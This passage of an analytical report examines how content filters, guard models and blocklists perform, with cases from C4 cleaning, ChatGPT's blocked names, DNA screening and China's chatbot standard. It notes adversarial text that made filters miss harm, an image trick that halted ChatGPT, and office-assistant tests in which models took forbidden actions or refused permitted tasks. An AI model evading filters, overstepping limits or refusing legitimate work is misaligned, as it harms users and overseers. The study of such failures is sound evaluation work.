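Widening the band of uncertain scores helps a little. Tripling its width, from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of the middle, raised F1 on unfamiliar sources from 0.478 to 0.573 but hardly changed it on familiar prompts. An operator who tuned the band on familiar traffic would therefore see no reason to widen it.

The regex stage is the only part of the study that tests hand-written rules. On familiar prompts, it cut the average time from 49 to 32 milliseconds by deciding 18% of them before LightGBM ran, but F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909. The paper doesn't report how many of the regex stage's verdicts were wrong. If the patterns only block prompts and LightGBM's threshold stayed the same, the drop amounts to roughly 400 extra false alarms among 2,756 harmless prompts, which would raise the pipeline's false-positive rate from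 2.5% to about 17%.

The SVM alone scored 0.964 in about 3 milliseconds, so it was faster and more accurate than the patterns and LightGBM together.

The patterns also stopped matching when the text changed.

| Condition | Share of prompts that the regex stage settled | F1 of LightGBM alone | F1 with the regex stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 17.7% | 0.968 | 0.909 |
| Altered | 4.5% | 0.948 | 0.942 |
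| Unfamiliar | less than 0.1% | 0.412 | 0.435 |

Changing the spelling of the same prompts eliminated about three-quarters of the matches. On unfamiliar sources, the patterns caught one of 3,196 attacks. They lowered F1 least where they matched least, so a smaller loss does not show that they worked better. If this regex stage had been the fallback during an outage, it would have let through almost every unfamiliar attack. Other patterns might do better, and the study covers only English, but nobody could have predicted this result from how the patterns behaved on familiar data.

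### Current filters across domains and policies

The performance of commercial and open filters also varies with the subject. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them in eight domains, including social media, finance and computer code. The team collected more than 150 published policies, extracted over 1,000 rules from them, and had language models write examples that broke each rule. For each harmful example, they also produced a harmless one on the same topic, so that a filter couldn't succeed by recognising the topic alone. The table gives F1 scores for six of the filters.

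| Filter | Private messages | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM, open) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, open) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, open) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS, commercial) | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI, commercial) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
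| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft, commercial) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Half of the examples are harmful, so flagging everything would score 0.67. On code, even the best of the 19 filters scored only 0.64. The commercial filters scored low partly because they were built for a different purpose. Microsoft's classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, not financial fraud. A customer who assumed that "content safety" included fraud would still be unprotected against it. On social media text, which is closer to what most of these products are for, average precision was 0.70 and average recall 0.48. The filters tended to let harmful text through rather than block harmless text.

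A newer version of a classifier isn't always better. Across four generations of Llama Guard, average F1 on categories from Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 to 0.61, but the score for hate speech dropped slightly between the third and fourth. On examples based on the EU's data-protection law, the second generation scored 0.64 and the fourth 0.06.

Filters that do well on ordinary text can also fail when someone tries to evade them. The team took harmful examples that five of the best filters had all caught and added text designed to mislead the filters. WildGuard then missed 20% of the examples and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%, although Granite had the higher F1 on ordinary examples in several domains.

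Because language models wrote the examples, the scores are better for comparing filters than for predicting errors on real traffic. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

A more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, covers newer filters, including Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. The testing company produced it in partnership with NVIDIA but says it did the analysis independently. Each filter judged the same 7,232 prompts from three public collections. One contains real questions to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another has 250 safe prompts with alarming words in them and 200 unsafe prompts. The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three collections. The share of unsafe prompts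 in each collection affects that average, since a filter that flagged everything would score about 0.13 on the chatbot questions and 0.62 on the collection with alarming words.

Artificial Analysis concludes that no single filter is best and that a high-stakes service should consider recall on the kinds of harm relevant to it before the overall average. The test covers only text prompts, not images or chatbot responses. Neither this comparison nor POLY-GUARD includes a plain word list, so they don't measure how much worse a fallback list would perform than the filter it replaces.

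A nude statue might be fine on a museum's website but not in a children's game, so some filters accept a written policy along with each item. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters on 2,000 cases under 28 versions of the rules and finds that existing filters are brittle when the policy changes. An operator can rewrite a blocklist for a new policy in minutes, but only if the policies differ just in which words or known pictures they forbid.

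A policy mismatch can be hard to tell from a broken set-up. Majhi and colleagues reported an F1 of zero for the smallest Llama Guard 3 in all three conditions, which they attributed to its categories not including jailbreaks. Yet their unfamiliar sources include AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongReject, which Kang and colleagues describe as mostly straightforward unsafe instructions. A general safety filter should catch some of those. In POLY-GUARD, the same model had a recall and precision of around 50% in most domains, about the same as random guessing on a balanced test.

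### Which shifts hurt which filters more

| Shift | What suffers more | What nobody in these studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Word lists, when precision is equal | Lists on speech that they didn't help to select, outside English and Spanish |
| Subject | Word lists, when the harm is a threat and not an obscenity | Lists for weapons and self-harm |
| Spelling | Hand-written patterns, and learned filters that never saw altered text | A list and a neural network whose makers prepared both for the same changes |
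| Source or platform | Anything fitted to one source, whether a list or a model | Ready-made lists that judge whole messages on several platforms |
| Medium | Skin-colour rules, on old evidence | A colour rule and a current classifier on the same pictures |
| Policy | Learned filters with fixed categories | How much harm a rewritten list catches |
| Dialect and time | Unknown | The same filter on two dialects, or on old and new messages |

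The case against rules is strongest when the language or subject changes, because a learned classifier can use meaning and a list can't. The case against learned models is strongest when the platform changes, but the evidence comes mainly from an older model and the narrow task of marking toxic words. When spelling changes, the results depend so much on the training data that a general ranking of the two would be misleading.

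The lack of evidence on how lists and classifiers perform over time is a problem because people constantly coin new slang and code words, and the main attraction of a list is that operators can update it quickly. To find out whether they update it quickly enough, someone would have to freeze a list and a classifier, run both on labelled messages from each of the following months, and then repeat the test with the updates included.

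## Harmless material that gets blocked

A filter can receive unfamiliar subject matter even on a single platform, because users talk about different things. Most users rarely use the words on a blocklist, but a nurse, a crime reporter, a sex educator or someone describing their own abuse may use them every day and so trigger far more false alarms.

A single false-positive rate hides this because it averages over everyone:

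overall false-positive rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of harmless messages × group's false-positive rate)

Suppose a blocklist flags 20% of harmless messages in which survivors of abuse describe what happened to them, and 1% of other harmless messages. If the survivors' messages make up 0.5% of harmless traffic, the overall false alarm rate is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20%, or about 1.1%. An operator who tested the list on 1,000 random harmless messages would expect only five from survivors. About one of those would be flagged, along with about ten other messages, so the operator would be unlikely to notice the higher rate for survivors. If the list's errors were independent, a survivor who sent ten such messages would have an 89% chance of at least one block, compared with 10% for someone who sent ten other harmless messages.

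### The word list that cleaned C4

The best-known case is C4, a large collection of web text that Google researchers built to train language models. They cleaned it partly with a list of mostly sexual words, dropping text that contained any of them, whatever the context. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the collection in 2021. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), they found that such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with innocent mentions of body parts and identities.

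Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how the same list affects mentions of different people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a free public database. They then ran several filters and counted the sentences each would remove. They use "post-colonial" for a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

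| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (a list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier (learned) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (learned) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective (learned) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

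The C4 list removed nearly twice the share of sentences about Western women as about Western men. Two of the learned classifiers removed much less text overall, but their ratios were worse, at about three to one and four to one. Perspective removed sentences about each group at almost equal rates. There was no such clear pattern by origin, since the C4 list removed fewer sentences about post-colonial men than about Western men, while Hatebase removed more.

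These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody labelled the sentences as harmful or harmless. If the web has more pornography about actresses than about actors, even a perfect filter would remove more sentences about women. The figures also cover only people with a Wikidata entry.

### Seven filters on the same sentences

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared training-data filters with guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe and which companies put around chatbots. The team ran four filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or region of origin. The filters were the C4 list, Hatebase and two learned models, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge.

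They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two systems would produce by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| C4 word list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| C4 word list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
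| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| C4 word list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

Two of the guard models agreed more with the C4 list than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model, even though two of those filters are learned.

The correlation between the guard models and the word list doesn't show that the models only match words. The list contains sexual words, and the guard models' makers trained them to flag sexual content, so even a model that classified every sentence by its meaning would flag most of the same pornography as the list.

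A kappa of 0.5 also allows a lot of disagreement. If the list and the model each flagged half of 1,000 sentences, they would both flag 375 and both pass 375, so the model would clear a quarter of the sentences that the list matched. The guard models flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of about 257,000 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on those sentences were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers.

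The correlation suggests that an operator who adds this list to one of these models will gain less than if the two checks were independent. It is also compatible with the worrying explanation that a model reacts to the word itself and so repeats the list's false alarms. The audit didn't test for this, but someone could do so by replacing listed words in harmless sentences with neutral synonyms and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

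### Who gets flagged, and would people agree?

The audit also reports how often each system flagged mentions of different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
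| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far too high to describe ordinary text, where the C4 list removed 2% to 4% of sentences about named people. According to the paper, they come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100% for every group, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. Comparisons between groups are more informative than the rates themselves, but here too the study didn't hold the topic constant, so sentences about transgender people in this set may really include more pornography.

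Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but their tables show more mixed results. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men, though the size of the gap varied. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which the paper attributes to a lack of relevant vocabulary in its slur list. A list without those words will also miss abuse aimed at transgender people.

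The most extreme figures are for Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% may mean that the set contained many near-identical sentences, such as copies of an advertisement, but the paper includes no analysis of this.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would keep comes from a film review that mentions a drag queen. Another, which Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic, describes how an examiner scrapes a wart to look inside it. One student called it useful health information.

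These percentages don't translate into a precision of about 10% in normal use, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard ones. The students agreed with each other on 85% of sentences (kappa 0.46), so two other readers might have drawn the line elsewhere. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads objectified women, but kept others because removal would make sex workers invisible. A sentence can also be worth keeping in training data but unsuitable for a children's chatbot to repeat.

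### David Mayer and his namesakes

A blocklist entry can also affect only a handful of people, whom bulk studies of identity terms would miss. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed on the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that any prompt containing the name ended the chat at once, as did the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and traced the failures to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software, could get responses containing all the names.

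Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. Ars Technica infers that the filter began with his case and that OpenAI added the other names after similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation, and Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it removed that block within days. The names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still broke ChatGPT when Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* appeared in early December.

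OpenAI never said which David Mayer the entry was for. One candidate is a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. His travel plans had already been thwarted and his payments frozen because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias.

The entry applied to every David Mayer, whoever it was meant for. A teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't use ChatGPT to sort the class list. Blocking names was also a poor way to prevent libel. The entry for Hood blocked true statements about him along with false ones, and would presumably have missed a false story that called him only "the mayor". Strangers could also use the block to stop ChatGPT. An engineer, Riley Goodside, put "David Mayer" in barely legible letters on a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

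Testing on ordinary text would have exposed most of this, but a random sample would not have been enough. If a name occurs in one message in a million, a sample of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of containing it. The operator has to search for the entry in a large body of text, such as a news archive, and read the results. A few minutes of reading would probably have turned up several different people with a name as common as David Mayer, and a search for Brian Hood would have turned up accurate news reports about him.

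### What current learned filters block

A learned filter can in principle distinguish a toxicologist's question from a poisoner's, and recent tests suggest that some do so fairly well. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four learned filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, about topics such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and 1,000 harmless ones from a medical licensing exam. They wrote the dangerous questions in plausible clinical language so that simple keyword rules wouldn't catch them, but they didn't check this by running a word list.

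| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked (main text) | Harmless questions blocked (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 (98.6%) | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 (96.6%) | 3.8% | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 1,044 (94.9%) | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 506 (46.0%) | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Several of these figures are inconsistent within the paper. According to its appendix, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both block more than 98% of the dangerous questions, but the reported count for ShieldGemma works out to 94.9%. The two false-positive rates reported for ShieldGemma differ by a factor of four. If a medical chatbot received a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, as in the earlier examples, ShieldGemma would raise about 14 false alarms for each harmful message it caught at the lower rate and about 56 at the higher.

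Even the higher rate may understate how often the filter would wrongly block professionals' questions. Exam questions usually describe a patient at length and ask for a diagnosis, so a filter might let them through because of their style. The wrongly blocked questions that Li and colleagues print are closer to what a professional would type. One asks which drugs relieve breathing distress in a dying patient, and another asks how intensive care doctors can prevent sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing.

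Paired tests avoid the problem of style by giving each harmful case a harmless counterpart. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 AI models as office assistants on such pairs. Both versions of a task had the same business goal, but the company's records permitted the action in one and forbade it in the other. The model vendors' safety filters ended 10 of the 13,500 runs, and none of the 6,768 runs on permitted tasks.

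That is a perfect score on false positives, but it is little evidence of how well the filters distinguish forbidden tasks from allowed ones, because they hardly ever acted. They ended only 10 of the 6,732 runs on forbidden tasks, eight of them on a single task, while the models took a prohibited action in 810. A disabled filter would have had almost the same record. The block messages that the paper quotes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's services concern cybersecurity, while most of the tasks involved things like payments and customer records.

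The pairs also show a limit of both blocklists and learned filters. In 115 of the 155 pairs where the model had to look something up, the user's messages were identical in both versions. A filter that reads only those messages has to treat both versions the same way, so it either misses the forbidden request or blocks the permitted one.

The models caused most of the lost legitimate work in these tests. GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in under 1% of runs where it was forbidden, but left 16% of permitted tasks unfinished. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 6% for prohibited actions and 4% for unfinished tasks. Some of the unfinished tasks were clearly refusals, though not all. In one, a hotel visitor asked for a colleague's room number, and the guest file listed the visitor as authorised. GPT 6.1 Sol refused in two of three attempts without opening the file.

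### Is over-blocking an acceptable price?

The usual defence of a crude filter is that a few annoyed users matter less than one bomb. Put as a formula, blocking is worthwhile when

precision > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, a filter is worth having as long as more than about one in 10,000 of its flags is correct. Almost any filter meets that standard, and I expect few operators would object to such a low bar for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent.

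If the filter wrongly refuses a chemistry student's question, the student can rephrase it, open a textbook or ask a teacher. But the test has to apply to each rule separately, because a filter can have high overall precision even if one of its rules is useless.

The formula also assumes that each false alarm has a small, fixed cost, which isn't true when people have to review the flags. The example filter flags 10,890 messages a day, 900 of them harmful. Suppose the service has ten reviewers, who can each read 480 messages in a shift, and releases whatever they don't get to. If they read in random order, they review 4,800 flagged messages, or 44%, and find about 400 of the harmful ones. A stricter filter with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would flag only 3,697 messages. The same reviewers could read them all and would find 700 harmful ones.

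| Filter | Harmful messages flagged | All flags | Flags read | Harmful messages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 900 | 10,890 | 4,800 | about 400 |
| Recall 70%, false-positive rate 0.3% | 700 | 3,697 | 3,697 | 700 |

Reading the highest-scoring messages first would narrow the gap, but a plain word list doesn't produce scores. Holding unread messages instead of releasing them would stop the harmful ones, but it would also delay thousands of harmless ones.

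The defence is weakest for self-harm and overdoses. When a filter blocks a weapons request, it protects third parties, and the people it wrongly refuses lose little. A self-harm filter often turns away the person it is meant to protect. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 questions about overdoses in a month, and 20 come from people who have already swallowed too many pills. If a quarter of them stop looking for help after the refusal, five go without advice. None of the studies above followed people after a block, so the real share is unknown, but a lack of complaints is no reason to assume it is zero.

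Li and colleagues measured some of the help that filters block by scoring whether each reply to a dangerous question gave safe and useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Without a filter, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions and scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe guidance. With Llama Guard in front of it, unsafe answers fell to 0.1%, but the guidance score fell to 1.3 because nearly every question got a bare refusal. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe answers but also replaced more than a thousand careful ones. The same filter was much more worthwhile for Mistral 7B, which answered 39% of the questions unsafely on its own.

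Much of that loss comes from the wording of the refusal rather than the decision to block. An operator could replace the bare refusal with a fixed message that gives the numbers for emergency services, a poison centre and a crisis line. This would work equally well with a word list.

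## Four sectors that rely on lists, and how each tests them

Weighing wrongful blocks against misses requires counting both, and practice varies widely. The four cases below range from lists of known pictures, where a match is rarely a false alarm, to lists of words checked against pupils' messages, where it often is.

### Known images of child abuse

British regulation relies heavily on lists of child abuse material. Some hold hashes of pictures that investigators or charities have already identified, and others hold the web addresses where such pictures appear. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services responsible for dealing with illegal content. In its first codes of practice under the Act, Ofcom recommends that high-risk services check for both the known pictures and the listed addresses as a way to comply with their duties. These services include small file hosts, according to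 Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*.

When an upload matches, the service can remove it without anyone looking at it, as Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* points out. This spares reviewers from seeing abuse, but it also means nobody notices a false match unless the user complains or someone checks a sample.

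Ofcom's November 2026 *Statement* extended hash matching for child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites, and recommended it for terrorist content too. It also recommended that certain services use automated tools to find previously unidentified abuse images. These services include all file-sharing sites and the largest social networks, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. The measures still need to pass through Parliament, and Ofcom expects them to take effect from early 2027.

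A list of known pictures needs this kind of supplement because it has a ceiling:

share of all abuse images caught = share that is on the list × share of listed images that matching catches

If 70% of the abuse images uploaded to a service are on the list and matching catches 95% of those, the service catches 66.5% of the total. Even perfect matching would only raise this to 70%. Image generators make the problem worse, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list until someone finds it and adds its hash.

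A classifier for unknown images doesn't have this ceiling, but it usually raises far more false alarms. In the earlier example, a service that checked 10 million pictures a day against a hash list got ten false matches. Suppose the same uploads include 200 abuse images that aren't on the list, and the service adds a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The classifier catches 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless pictures.

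The difference matters because Ofcom also wants services to ban users who upload child abuse material. If each picture came from a different person and every flag led to a ban, the classifier would get about 60 innocent people banned for each offender. A human check is therefore much more important for the classifier than for the hash list. Ofcom's announcement gives no error rates for either tool.

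For lists of web addresses, the code focuses on maintenance. In the consolidated draft of June 2026, Ofcom expects the list's supplier to check addresses before adding them, remove those that no longer qualify, and protect the list from tampering. The service must regularly fetch the latest version. Old entries need removing because a website can delete the material or change owners, and the list then blocks a harmless site. These rules should prevent many errors, but they don't measure how many remain.

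### What Ofcom asks about hash-matching errors

Ofcom's rules for a related kind of list, hashes of intimate images shared without consent, show in detail how a regulator can handle errors without setting a minimum accuracy score. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) went before Parliament in June. By late November, Ofcom had been checking compliance for some months and had opened two investigations.

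The rules distinguish verified hashes, made from pictures that someone had confirmed as intimate image abuse when the hash went into the database, from unverified ones. After a match, the service proceeds as follows:

1. If the hash is unverified and has never matched anything before, the service treats the picture as suspect and reviews it.
2. For any other match, the service may take the picture down at once if it has enough confidence in the technology. Otherwise it reviews the picture.
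3. Human moderators check an "appropriate proportion" of everything the technology detects. The proportion depends on how well the technology has performed, how severe the harm could be, and what a wrong decision would do to the person who posted the picture.

With perceptual hashing, the service repeats the first step whenever it changes the configuration, which is sensible because an entry that gave correct matches at a distance of 20 may give wrong ones at 31. But a single review is a weak test of the threshold. If one in ten of an entry's matches is wrong, its first match will still be right nine times out of ten. Reviewers have to find the errors it misses through the continuing checks in the third step.

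The rules also distinguish errors in the database from errors in matching. If a moderator finds that a matched picture is harmless, the service should have the listed hash removed from the database only if it believes the picture's hash is identical to it. If the hashes are merely close, the picture may just resemble the listed abuse image, and removing the entry would let that image through.

The service must configure perceptual matching to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", review the balance at least every six months, and keep a written record of how it decided. It must consider the share of detected images that are false positives, how well it identifies those false positives, and its risk of hosting the images the matching is meant to detect, including any reasonably available information on how common they are.

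None of these items is a direct measurement of recall, but a service that knew how common the images were could calculate it:

recall = precision × number of flagged pictures / number of harmful pictures

Suppose the technology flags 500 pictures in a month and moderators confirm 450 of them, so precision is 90%. If an independent estimate puts the number of such pictures uploaded that month at 1,000, recall is 45%. The estimate can't come from the hash matching, because the calculation would then assume that the list misses nothing. A service without an independent estimate can follow the rules carefully but can measure only its precision.

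A fixed pass mark would be easier to enforce, but whether a tool passed would depend heavily on the test. A tool could reach 99% recall on exact copies and fail on cropped ones, so the regulator would also have to specify the mix of altered pictures. Ofcom has considered numerical standards under a different power, to order services to use accredited technology against terrorist content and child abuse material. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) asked what the minimum accuracy standards for that technology could be, and Ofcom later planned to publish its advice to the government in spring 2026.

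### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem with altered copies. A customer, such as a university laboratory, sends a sequence of letters, and the company builds the molecule. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) describe this step as a choke point because a digital design can't do physical harm until someone makes it.

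The list here consists of sequences of concern, such as those that encode known toxins. Screening software checks each order for similarity to entries on the list. As with perceptual hashing, the supplier has to choose a threshold, and a loose one flags legitimate research because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The supplier usually puts a matching order on hold while its staff review the sequence and the customer.

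Wittmann and colleagues tested whether existing screening tools would flag altered versions of known proteins of concern. Microsoft, whose researchers led the work, reports that thousands of these variants got through. The researchers and the tools' suppliers then updated the threat databases and adjusted the software. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

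| Trial | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Thousands of variants missed |
| After the update | 97% of the most dangerous sequences caught, 3% missed |

Subtracting one of these results from the other doesn't give the improvement. The first is a count of misses, and turning it into a rate requires the number of variants tested. The second is a rate, but only for the most dangerous group, and a tool could do much better or worse on the remaining variants.

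The labels are also less certain than in a test with pictures. A reviewer can look at a photograph and decide whether it shows abuse, but the altered sequences were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the resulting proteins would behave. Some of the sequences, whether missed or caught, might have been harmless, so the 97% is recall on sequences predicted to be dangerous. That is a reasonable target for a filter whose misses could be disastrous, and making the proteins to test the predictions would create the danger the screening is meant to prevent.

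A detection rate also doesn't measure how many legitimate orders the updated tools delay. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, ten of which are dangerous, and an update raises the detection rate from 70% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The update stops about three more dangerous orders and delays about 2,000 more legitimate ones. Many people would accept those delays to stop a dangerous toxin, but a small review team might then read each flagged order less carefully.

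Even so, the evidence is more useful than what exists for most word lists. The team tested the tools on inputs the lists were likely to handle badly, the suppliers changed the tools, and a second trial measured the result. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz, concludes that updated software can flag proteins of concern even when their sequences have been altered. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA supplier that took part, concludes that companies need to keep re-evaluating their screening tools as new variants appear.

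The software is still limited to screening for known proteins of concern, as one reviewer notes in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, which gathers experts' reactions to new research. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is harder. It is like finding abuse images that nobody has identified, except that a person can recognise a new abuse image by looking at it.

### Public chatbots in China

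Chinese regulators set a minimum size for the keyword list. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. Its predecessor, TC260-003, dates from February 2024 and set the same minimum sizes for the keyword library and the banks of test questions, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

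| Item | Requirement in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly |
| Questions that test for harmful answers | at least 2,000, updated at least monthly |
| Acceptable answers in a sample of at least 1,000 of those questions | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500, with at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500, with at most 5% refused |
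| Acceptable training data, checked by people | at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items or more |
| Acceptable training data, checked automatically | at least 98% of a sample of 10% of the data or more |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subversion and separatism to terrorism and pornography. The keyword library needs at least 200 entries for each of these. Another nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100 entries. The other 14, including harm to a person's physical or mental health, have no keyword minimum, but the test questions must cover them.

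Providers filter training data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and they check user input with keywords and classifiers. The 2024 version called for measures such as suspending users who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number but requires them to announce it.

Such a rule turns a filter's false alarms into suspensions, and it affects some users more than others. Suppose a person sends 100 harmless messages a day and the provider counts every match as a violation without review. If each message has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independent of the others, the chance of five or more flags in a day is about 0.3%. For a historian who writes about sensitive events and whose messages each have a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance is about 56%.

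The standard requires models that run on a user's device to have a security module that reviews their output with tools such as keyword libraries. The device fetches new keywords when it connects to the network, so a phone that stays offline keeps using an old list even when the provider updates the list on its servers every week.

### Is a long list an accurate one?

A list's recall depends on how many harmful messages contain at least one entry, so having 10,000 entries doesn't guarantee strong protection. The category minimums add up to 2,500 entries (8 × 200 + 9 × 100). A provider can fill the other 7,500 places with anything relevant, including different spellings of the same few words.

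Suppose 60% of the harmful messages sent to a service contain at least one of 500 common terms, and adding 9,500 rarer terms raises this to 65%. If each rarer term also matches one harmless message in a million, with no overlap, together they add 0.95 percentage points to the false-positive rate. On the example service, with 1,000 harmful messages among 1,000,000 a day, the longer list catches 50 more harmful messages and causes about 9,500 more false alarms, or 190 for each additional harmful message caught. The provider needs most of the rarer terms to reach the minimum, whether or not they improve the filter.

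A minimum size is still useful. It rules out a token list of 50 swear words, makes providers think about each of the 17 categories, and takes an inspector only minutes to check. Requiring weekly updates also helps lists keep up with new slang, at least when providers add useful words. The size of a list is therefore some evidence of effort and coverage, but it is weak evidence of recall and no evidence of precision. The biology blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had far fewer terms than the Chinese minimum, yet it matched 98% of the scientific papers it targeted.

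The standard's pass rates don't fill this gap, because they apply to other parts of the system. The 90% rule covers "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's output before any other processing, so a keyword filter that checks answers after the model has written them can't affect the result. The test questions are also meant to provoke harmful answers, so a 90% pass rate doesn't imply that one in ten answers to ordinary users is harmful.

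Keywords can, however, help to grade the test. The standard requires the model's answers to be checked both by people and by technical means such as keywords and classifiers, and the model has to reach 90% on each check. A list with poor recall makes the second check easier to pass. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are harmful, so the model would fail the human check with 85%. If the provider's list catches half of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the automatic check flags only 75, and the model passes it with 92.5%. The model still fails overall because of the human check, which is a good reason to require both.

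The standard requires a higher pass rate when training data is checked automatically (98%) than when people check it (96%). It doesn't explain the difference, but the drafters may have expected automatic tools to find fewer problems. If people find 4% of the data unacceptable and an automatic check of similar data finds 2%, the tools are catching about half of the unacceptable data, assuming no false alarms.

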